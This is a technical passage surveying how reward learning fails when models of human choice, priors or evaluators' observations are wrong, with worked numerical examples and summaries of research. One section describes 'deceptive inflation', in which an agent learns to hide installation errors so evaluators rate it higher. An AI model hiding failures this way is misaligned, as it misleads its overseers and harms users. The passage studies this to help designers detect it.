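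The best repair is to model each annotator's taste separately, as a draw from a population distribution. The posterior for the population then stays wide until more annotators take part. A cruder repair is to temper the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power below one, here about 1/10.9.

### A regression that misses its best hypothesis

In these examples, the posterior reached the best available hypothesis or one tied with it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) describe a simple regression in which the posterior does not reach the best hypothesis for a long time, even though that hypothesis has plenty of prior probability.

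The learner predicts a number y from up to 50 predictors. Each hypothesis uses the first p predictors, for some p from 0 to 50, and assumes normal noise with the same variance at every data point. The prior on p declines slowly as p increases, and the coefficients and variance have standard priors. In the experiment with a correct model, y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors plus noise with variance 1/40.

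To make the model wrong, the experimenters tossed a fair coin for each observation. On heads, they set y and every predictor to zero. On tails, they generated the observation as before but doubled the noise variance to 1/20, which kept the average variance at 1/40. The model's only error is its assumption of constant noise. The closest hypothesis has p = 4, the correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40. The observations at zero lie exactly on its regression line, so they might seem harmless.

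On average over 30 runs, standard Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, the posterior moved to hypotheses with far too many predictors and implied that its predictions were more accurate than they were. According to the 2014 version, its squared error averaged about three times that of the best hypothesis over roughly the first 100 observations. The posterior recovered only with much more data. Allowing 100 predictors instead of 50 delayed the recovery, but made almost no difference when the model was correct.

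The failure happens because a Bayesian learner forecasts with a mixture of its hypotheses. Hypotheses with many predictors and different coefficients give different forecasts when the predictors are large, but nearly the same forecast when all the predictors are zero. Their mixture therefore gives a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which resembles the real pattern of noise better than any single hypothesis can. Because the mixture forecasts well, Bayes' rule keeps probability on hypotheses that are individually poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture had forecast better than the best hypothesis by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the learner's own model and prior.

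This can happen only if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than every single hypothesis. It therefore cannot happen in a space that contains all mixtures of its members, but most designers would want to include far fewer hypotheses than that. The experiments suggest that with infinitely many predictors, the posterior might never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen say they have not proved this for regression, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved something similar for a more artificial classification problem.

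The experimenters say they chose an unusually harmful design, but they also found a smaller effect when the easy observations were close to zero instead of exactly zero. They cite work by de Heide in which a method that gives the likelihood less weight beat standard Bayesian inference on several real data sets. A reward learner trained on numerical ratings could face similar data if people all gave the same rating on easy prompts and disagreed widely on hard ones.

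### When the agent's actions shape the evidence

The analysis so far assumes a fixed source of evidence. If an agent's actions determine what it observes, the closest hypothesis can change as the agent's behaviour changes. In *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, Nyarko (1991) found that a seller with a wrong model of demand may never settle on a price.

Esponda and Pouzo give a numerical version. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and on average sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges the seller considers.

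If the seller always charged 2, the best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100 compared with 68 at the low price, so the seller would want to raise the price. If the seller always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict sales of 27 to 30 at the low price, for a revenue of at least 53 compared with 20 at the high price, so the seller would want to lower it. The seller therefore can't stay at either price forever. Unlike the seller in Harrison and colleagues' example, who stopped learning at an uninformative price, this one keeps receiving informative evidence and misreading it.

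Esponda and Pouzo define a resting point for such agents, which they call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It consists of a strategy and a belief that satisfy two conditions:

- the strategy is optimal given the belief; and
- the belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the strategy takes them.

The second condition is Berk's theorem applied to evidence that the agent produces itself. It does not restrict beliefs about actions the agent never takes, beyond the restrictions already built into the hypothesis space. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the seller is indifferent between them. The occasional high price lowers average revenue by about 2%.

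Some wrong models lead to the right action. In another of their examples, a worker chooses how much to earn under a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate is constant. If the tax on an income x is 0.2x² and the cost of earning it is x²/2, the best income is 0.71. A worker who models the tax as a fixed amount plus a constant rate learns the correct marginal rate at their own income, which is the quantity the decision depends on, and so earns 0.71. A worker who models the tax as proportional to income learns the average rate, which is half the marginal one, and earns 0.83.

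An assistant can also end up with evidence that appears to confirm a bad choice. Suppose it gives each user either a short answer or a detailed one and records whether the user is satisfied. It has two hypotheses, and neither is right:

| | Satisfied with a short answer | Satisfied with a detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity hypothesis | 80% | 50% |
| Detail hypothesis | 40% | 60% |
| Actual users | 65% | 85% |

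If the assistant believes the brevity hypothesis, it gives short answers, and the satisfaction rate is 65%. In KL divergence, this is closer to the 80% that the brevity hypothesis predicts than to the 40% that the detail hypothesis predicts, so the evidence favours the brevity hypothesis. If the assistant believes the detail hypothesis, it gives detailed answers, and the satisfaction rate of 85% favours the detail hypothesis. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, but users are much better off in the second.

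Deliberate experimentation, which worked for Harrison and colleagues' seller, is less reliable here. An assistant that believes the brevity hypothesis and gives detailed answers 10% of the time will still become more certain of that hypothesis, because the evidence from the other 90% of answers outweighs the evidence from the detailed ones. The detail hypothesis gains probability only if more than about 35% of answers are detailed.

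### Which outcomes can last

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, and that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium. They leave open whether behaviour converges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, made progress by tracking how often the agent has taken each action, since those frequencies can settle even if the action keeps changing. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that when the agent has two actions, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium with probability one under fairly general assumptions about the hypotheses. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge in certain settings where actions are continuous and a single number can summarise the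 agent's beliefs.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) show that only "uniform" equilibria can be long-run outcomes. Roughly, an equilibrium is uniform if its action is optimal under every hypothesis that ties for best fit. This is probably because the posterior wanders between tied hypotheses, as it does with the fair coin, so an agent will sooner or later abandon an action that is optimal under only one of them.

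The assistant's two equilibria have no such ties, so either can last. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a similar case for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The agent ends in one of the two equilibria, each with a definite probability. Two copies of the assistant serving identical groups of users could therefore become certain of opposite hypotheses because their first few users happened to respond differently.

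## Measuring the damage from wrong models of human choice

A designer can use Berk's theorem to work out where the posterior concentrates under a wrong human model, but not how much harm the error does. The harm depends on which part of the model is wrong and on how the agent uses the rewards it learns. An assistant can misjudge β by a factor of two and still rank every option correctly, but in the worst case an error of 0.01 in a discount factor can lead it to a bad choice.

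### A wrong rationality parameter

Suppose an assistant can tidy a user's notes, which is worth 1.0 to the user, and estimates this value by asking the user to compare tidied notes with untouched ones. The user's β is 1, so the user picks the tidied notes 73% of the time. The assistant assumes that β is 2, so it infers from the same 73% that tidying is worth only 0.5. Tidying also carries a penalty of 0.7, which the designer measured separately and entered by hand. The assistant therefore calculates a net loss of 0.2 and leaves the notes alone, when tidying them would have produced a net gain of 0.3.

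More evidence only makes the assistant more confident. After 100 comparisons, its estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it still assigns about a 4% probability to tidying being worthwhile. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.011 and the cost is almost 18 standard deviations above the estimate.

In the long run, the learned difference equals the true one multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β. Every difference changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A wrong β does harm when the assistant compares a learned reward with a number from another source, such as the designer's cost or another kind of feedback. Suppose the assistant learns about one benefit, worth 1, from careful comparisons with β = 2, and about another, worth 1.5, from hurried comparisons with β = 1. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it will learn values of 2 and 1.5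 and rank the two benefits in the wrong order.

When evidence is scarce, overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people who gave five pieces of feedback in small grid worlds. One learner assumed β = 1, and another first estimated β from feedback on four known reward functions. When the simulated people were noisier than β = 1 implies, the first learner did much worse than the second, which did about as well as a learner that knew the true β.

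The reason is that a high assumed β makes a slip look like strong evidence. If a person picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative, that pick has a probability of 27% under the true reward function at β = 1, but only 0.7% at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. That seems right for short runs of feedback, but their main measure (they report similar trends on others) was how well an agent would act on the learned rewards alone, which doesn't depend on the rewards' overall scale. A low guess would not have been safe for the assistant with the notes, because at an assumed β of 0.5 it would have learned a benefit of 2.0 and given up 1.5 for something worth 1.0.

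Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven real people, estimating β helped with demonstrations, which the experimenters had made hard to give, but made no difference with comparisons, which were easy. *Human irrationality* found that assuming a nearly rational person (β = 10) damaged the inferred rewards far more than the biases did. In one example, a person who sees only a few steps ahead takes a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to see. The learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

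A recent experiment with language models suggests that errors of scale are hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went undetected. Wu then corrupted the training labels of reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the result of the usual test, which measures how often the model picks the preferred answer of a pair.

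Simple arithmetic gives much the same result. If a quarter of labels are flipped at random, an answer that should win 73% of comparisons wins 62%, and a Bradley–Terry learner infers a reward difference of 0.47 instead of 1. The better answer still ranks higher, so a test that checks only rankings can't detect the error.

### What inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when a learner can infer a person's reward function from their behaviour despite having the wrong model of how they choose. The learner assumes the person follows model f, but they follow model g. Given unlimited data on the person's behaviour, the learner returns some reward function that would produce this behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every reward function the learner could return is equivalent to the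 true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (noisily rational) | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
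| Always optimal | None | None |
| Maximises reward plus weighted entropy | A wrong weight, and others that are hard to describe | A wrong weight only |

According to the first entry, a learner with the exponential model can be wrong about almost everything to do with people's mistakes and still identify the best action, provided that people choose that action most often. But it learns only what is best in the environment it observed. If that option later becomes unavailable, the learner may be wrong about which one is second best. The condition also fails for people who regularly give in to a temptation, such as a smoker who wants to quit.

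These results all assume that the learner knows the person's discount factor and how actions lead to outcomes. Potential shaping doesn't change the choices predicted by any of the three models in the table, so even a slightly wrong discount factor removes the guarantee.

In the earlier report-writing example, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. The evidence can't rule out a reward function that places a potential of 1,000 on having an outline. At the learner's discount factor this addition is harmless, because the person gains 910 on making the outline and loses 1,000 one step later, which is equivalent to losing 910 now. At the person's discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is equivalent to losing only 900 now, so the outline seems to bring a bonus of 10, while the real options are worth 6 and 9.

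In a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate replace equivalence with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no model that ignores potential shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for models that ignore redistribution among an action's possible outcomes if the transition probabilities are wrong. The cause is similar to that in the earlier example with rewards of 101 and −99, where a shift of one percentage point changed the expected reward.

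These are worst cases, and they rely on reward functions with enormous terms that cancel. A prior that gives a potential of 1,000 very low probability would remove most of the danger in the outline example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, if the set still contains the true reward function.

They also prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in behaviour. Suppose a user with β = 1 values answer A 0.01 more than answer B, and so picks A 50.25% of the time. If some quirk lowers that share by half a percentage point, the learner will infer the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error by this measure. The mistake loses the user only 0.01 in a single decision between A and B, so the theorem is more worrying for an agent that will repeat the decision a million times.

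### When the error stays bounded

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model's predicted behavior, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

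Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, with continuous actions, for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the model for which the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person who favoured one steering angle would presumably also favour angles close to it.

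Their second theorem gives a bound:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence is an average over the states the person actually visits, at the true reward. The bound has two main conditions:

- the evidence must single out one true set of reward parameters; and
- the log-probability of each action, under both the real policy and the assumed one, must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c.

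The second condition roughly means that once raising a reward makes someone less likely to take an action, raising it further can't make them more likely to take it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

The assistant that assumed β = 2 meets both conditions if the possible differences in reward are limited. The divergence between its model and the user is 0.083 nats. If differences lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.07 and the guarantee is that the error is at most 1.5, while the actual error is 0.5. If differences can be as large as 5, c falls to 0.0002 and the bound rises to a useless 30. The guarantee is therefore informative only when people's choices are far from predictable.

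In experiments, the reward error did shrink as the model of human choice improved. The simulated people misjudged how often they would slip in a grid world, undervalued later rewards, or were still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, most of whom did not properly account for gravity. As the researchers changed the assumed model in stages from near-optimal play to an imitation of these players, the inferred reward improved.

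Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate seem to disagree most directly about discount factors. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, so the reward error is bounded too, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that no useful bound exists. Both are right, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that rules out a useful bound. In each of their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the reward could not include a hidden potential of 1,000.

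*Quantifying the Sensitivity* also objects to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two tiny rewards can be close together and still make opposite actions optimal. This objection is weaker when the parameter is something like a position. In practice, a designer needs to know how many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. If the hypothesis space is small and the evidence identifies one member of it, a better human model should give better rewards, but this is not assured for a flexible reward network trained on demonstrations.

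### Options the person never had

A choice is evidence about a person's values only in relation to what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

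The same thing can happen with an assistant's answers. Suppose a user prefers the second of two answers by 1, but half the time doesn't scroll down far enough to see it and accepts the first. The user then chooses the second answer only 37% of the time. A learner that assumes the user always saw both will become certain that the first answer is better by 0.55. The learner reverses the preference whenever the user sees the second answer less than about 68% of the time.

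Freedman and colleagues classified these errors by whether the learner leaves out options the person had, adds options the person lacked, or does both. They ran 24 simulated cases of each kind in grid worlds with patches of lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. The table gives the average regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Could the person choose the best option? | The learner's error | Average regret |
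|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds unreal options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds unreal options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The first two figures mirror each other because swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the person would make the same choice from either. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Some errors help the robot by luck, because they make it more confident of the truth than the evidence justifies.

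The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one case, a person had only two long routes through lava and chose the slightly better one. The learner's list contained that route and several shorter, safer ones that the person couldn't take, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes with a lot of lava. Such cases were rare. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, and a few cases with high regret, including one of 24.7, account for most of the average.

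Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few, since the learner is then less likely to mistake a poor choice for the worst available. This wouldn't help with the user who doesn't scroll, because the error there comes from listing an option the user never saw. Recording what the user saw would prevent that error.

### When people disagree

A human model can also be wrong because it describes one person when the evidence comes from many. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer B by 10, and everyone votes for the answer they prefer without error. A wins 60% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry learner with β = 1 infers that A is better by 0.41, and after 1,000 votes zero is more than six standard deviations away. But the average user is better off with B, by

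0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

(This assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's, which is itself open to dispute.)

Here the votes don't determine which option is better on average. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, the votes would be the same, but A would be better by 0.2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that for any method that learns one reward function from unlimited noise-free comparisons, there are populations for which it ranks the options differently from their average reward.

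Hidden context is anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the learner's input, such as who the annotator was, what instructions they had, and what mood they were in. A standard reward model trained on such data provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of winning against the others. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this result applies in the limit of unlimited comparisons, with a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

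The Borda ranking agrees with the average reward if hidden context acts like noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each. It disagrees with the average reward when a few people care enormously about some answers. Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under other voting rules.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the ranking can depend on which answers the developer happens to include. Two equally common types of user give three answers these rewards:

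| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, the Borda count also ranks answer 2 first, but at 4% it ranks answer 1 first, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about electric cars, where a modest change in how often each response appeared in the comparisons changed which response ranked first.

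Some noise in people's choices helps the learner. If everyone in the 60/40 example has β = 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost never does. B then wins 56% of the votes, so the learner correctly ranks B above A, although it estimates the difference as 0.25 instead of 3.4. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves limits on how much noise can help. It assumes that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, and evaluates a training method by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward the method achieves. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio better than about β/2. At β = 10, some populations would get only about a fifth of the reward they could have had.

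RLHF has a worst-case ratio of at least about β, and the ratio can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the model close to its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning, finds a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, and it achieves a ratio of β/2 with or without that constraint. This is the best possible guarantee about average reward, but it depends on users choosing with Bradley–Terry noise. In the noise-free 60/40 example, Nash learning would also choose A.

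Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another estimates probabilities for a fixed list of reward levels. Both fit the observed comparisons by maximum likelihood, treating each one as a comparison of random draws from the two answers' distributions. The spread of each distribution represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it doesn't vanish as evidence grows.

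In 2023 they tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models received no information about which standard applied. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, written to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
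|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring uses the bottom 1% point of each answer's distribution instead of its mean, so an answer scores badly if it does badly under one of the standards. Learning a distribution helped prevent jailbreaks only when combined with cautious scoring. The method did detect the mixture, however. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers themselves explained a 0.89 share of the variation in reward for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

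The theorem about averages still applies to distributional learning. In the 60/40 example, the mean-and-variance version must give A the higher mean, because A wins more than half the votes. Distributional learning is more useful for detecting that people disagree than for deciding what to do about it.

Knowing more about the annotators can help. Shirali and colleagues improve on the usual training method by pairing each comparison with another from the same person. If every type of user gives feedback on every comparison, the optimal policy can be learned, but their method for learning it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no consistent method that trains the policy directly can use the other comparisons. To use those, the developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type.

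### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an agent's work often see a log or a summary instead of the work itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened and compares expected rewards under that belief. If the learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns how good the work looked to the evaluator.

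Suppose an agent tries to install software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, and not trying is worth 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −8, since the user will discover it later. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 70% chance that it never tried. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −2.4.

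| Agent's policy | True expected reward | Reward the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 1.0 | 3.8 |

More comparisons will make the learner certain that hiding errors is better. The result reverses only if an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance of a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for when an agent looks better than the alternative by making the evaluator overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator underestimating it, for example by printing pages of detail that the user would rather not read. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the learner's optimal policy is not truly optimal but looks better than one that is. Lang and colleagues prove that the learner's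 policy must then have at least one of these faults.

Telling the learner what evaluators believe is only a partial remedy. Let G be the true total reward of each possible course of events, and let B be a matrix that gives, for each thing the evaluator might see, the probabilities they assign to each course of events. The feedback depends only on the product BG, so adding any G′ with BG′ = 0 to G leaves the feedback unchanged. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, rewards of 10 for both fit the feedback as well as 0 for the honest success and 20 for the success with errors set to be hidden. An agent that learned the second pair would go on hiding errors.

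Lang and colleagues tried this remedy in four small simulations. The standard learner never found the best action, and the learner with the correct B found it in three. In one of those three, the rewards were still ambiguous, and they attributed that success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in B causes only a proportionally small error in the learned rewards. This result is more favorable than those about discount factors, but like the bound of Hong and colleagues, it assumes that the evidence identifies the reward.

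Nobody can write down B for a real evaluator and a complicated task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore requires only a belief model flexible enough to represent every combination of rewards and feedback that the true model allows. It describes an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A flexible model can include that mistake even if the designer didn't predict it, but the extra flexibility may leave more reward functions that fit the feedback.

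Evaluators may also see everything an AI does without knowing its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same misalignment arises when people have to predict the consequences of an answer, and proposes showing them simulated outcomes before they judge it. For example, a user would rate confident advice about which laptop to buy after seeing a simulation of whether the laptop did what they needed, though the simulation's accuracy would still limit how accurate the rating could be.

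## Testing a posterior that has already narrowed

Most of the errors described so far end in a narrow posterior, so a designer can't judge from its width whether the learner is right. The designer can test the learner by simulating users, changing the prior, checking predictions, moving to a new environment or adding hypotheses. Each test catches errors that the others miss.

### Simulating users with known rewards

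The simplest simulation is Diaconis and Freedman's "what if" method, in which the designer invents a user with known rewards and checks whether the learner recovers them.

The designer can check the width of the learner's intervals systematically by drawing 1,000 reward functions from the prior, simulating a user for each, and counting how often a 90% interval contains the true value. If the computation is exact, this happens about 900 times, give or take 9 or 10, whatever the prior. With an approximation that halves the correct standard deviation, it would happen only about 590 times. Bajgar and colleagues found the fast method's posterior too narrow, so that method should fail this test.

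A bad prior can pass a calibration check that draws its simulated users from that prior. Suppose an assistant's picks reveal only that a user's values for brevity (a) and plain language (b) add up to 2. If the prior means are 0 and the prior variances are 1 for a and 0.01 for b, the posterior intervals are right on average, because users drawn from this prior hardly ever care much about plain language. Simulating a user with a = b = 1 exposes the problem, because the posterior then puts a at 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost ten standard deviations from the true value.

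Simulation also shows how much harm a suspected error, such as a wrong β, would do. But it can't show which β real users have. If the simulated users and the learner share the same wrong human model, the learner will do well in every simulation.

### Changing the prior

If the evidence has settled a question, a reasonable change to the prior should hardly move the answer. In the example above, raising the prior variance of b from 0.01 to 1 moves the estimate of a from 1.98 to 1, so the designer can see that the first answer came from the prior.

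However, this test works only if the designer changes the right part of the prior. Raising the prior variance of a from 1 to 4 moves the estimate only from 1.98 to 2.00, and a designer who tried nothing else would conclude that the evidence was strong. It is safer to vary the prior separately for every feature that might affect a decision.

Rerunning the inference with a new prior cannot reveal a mistake that both runs share. The assistant that wrongly assumed β = 2 valued tidied notes at 0.5 after 10,000 comparisons, when they were worth 1. If its prior had a variance of 1, moving the prior's centre from 0 to 5 would change the estimate by less than 0.001. A hypothesis with zero probability under both priors also stays at zero in both runs.

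### Comparing predicted choices with real ones

In a posterior predictive check, the designer simulates data from the posterior and compares them with the real data on some statistic. The statistic determines what the check can find. The learner with a flat prior correctly predicts that half of an alternating user's 400 picks will be short. But its simulated users switch between short and detailed answers about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 10, while the real user switched 399 times.

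The same check can detect correlation among each annotator's choices. If 10 annotators make 100 independent choices each, their shares of short picks should have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. In the earlier example, the standard deviation would be about 16 points.

The check misses any error that leaves the predictions right, such as mistaking one reward function for another in the same equivalence class. All the reward functions in a class predict the same distribution for any statistic of the picks, including accuracy, calibration, and performance on picks that the designer kept out of training. In the report-writing example, both R and R′ predict that the person will make an outline first 95% of the time, so a learner that is certain of R′ passes every such check even if R is true. Simulation or a changed prior can reveal that the equivalence class exists, but the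 designer needs another kind of evidence to find out which member is right.

### Moving to a new environment

A new environment can help distinguish competing reward functions if they predict different behaviour there. When sessions often ended right after the outline, the person outlined first in 8% of cases under R and 57% under R′. If R is true, ten observations in this setting typically give odds of more than 200 to 1 in its favour.

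A failed prediction in a new environment is harder to interpret than a successful one. The learned reward may be wrong, or the person may be more hurried there and so have a lower β. A successful prediction supports the learned reward only for the features that the new environment varied.

### Adding hypotheses

The designer can also add hypotheses and see whether the posterior moves. Suppose the assistant with the 70% and 40% hypotheses sees 240 short picks in 400. If a 60% hypothesis is added with a prior probability of 1%, and the 70% hypothesis has a prior of 49.5%, the 60% hypothesis ends up about 170 times as probable as the 70% one.

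Adding a reward hypothesis can also widen the posterior without improving the fit. If the assistant had considered only a dislike of length, adding a dislike of padding that fits equally well would split the probability between them. The assistant was certain earlier because it had left out the second explanation.

Shah and colleagues' experiments showed that better predictions are not enough reason to prefer the larger hypothesis space. And a designer can only add hypotheses that someone has thought of.

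### A low β as a warning

We can sometimes tell that a hypothesis is missing without knowing what it is. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues reasoned that if a person cares about something outside the hypothesis space, their behaviour will look nearly random under every available reward function. They therefore had a robot infer β together with the reward. If β is low for every reward function, probably none of them explains the person.

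Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The hypothesis space combined 19 weightings of these features with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. All weightings had the same overall size so that the values of β were comparable.

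When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations individually gave the right reward with a high β. All 12 together still gave the right reward, but with a β of only about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

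The method also erred toward both too much confidence and too little. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup near the table, a feature the robot did know about, most of them lowered it gradually. The best path under the robot's formula went straight down, so a single demonstration could look noisy, although all 12 demonstrations together identified the right feature.

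Bobu and colleagues also studied people who pushed the arm to correct it during a task. They estimated β by comparing the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else.

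In a study with 12 people, a robot that used this estimate ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β when people corrected a feature missing from the robot's model (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, the difference was not significant. Participants reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. That makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

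Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward feature from a wrong human model. A careless person would produce a low β, just as a missing feature would. Asking the same questions twice should help distinguish these two cases. Suppose a learner knows only about length, and a user cares only about jargon, which varies independently of length. The user's picks will look like coin tosses to the learner, but the user will give nearly the same answers the second time, whereas someone picking at random would change about half of them.

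The warning will appear less often as the hypothesis space becomes more flexible, because some reward function will fit almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues propose using more varied evidence, which a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain.

### Ensembles of reward models

For large reward models, developers often use disagreement within an ensemble in place of a posterior's width. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judges. They trained five much smaller models on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds, and in some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons.

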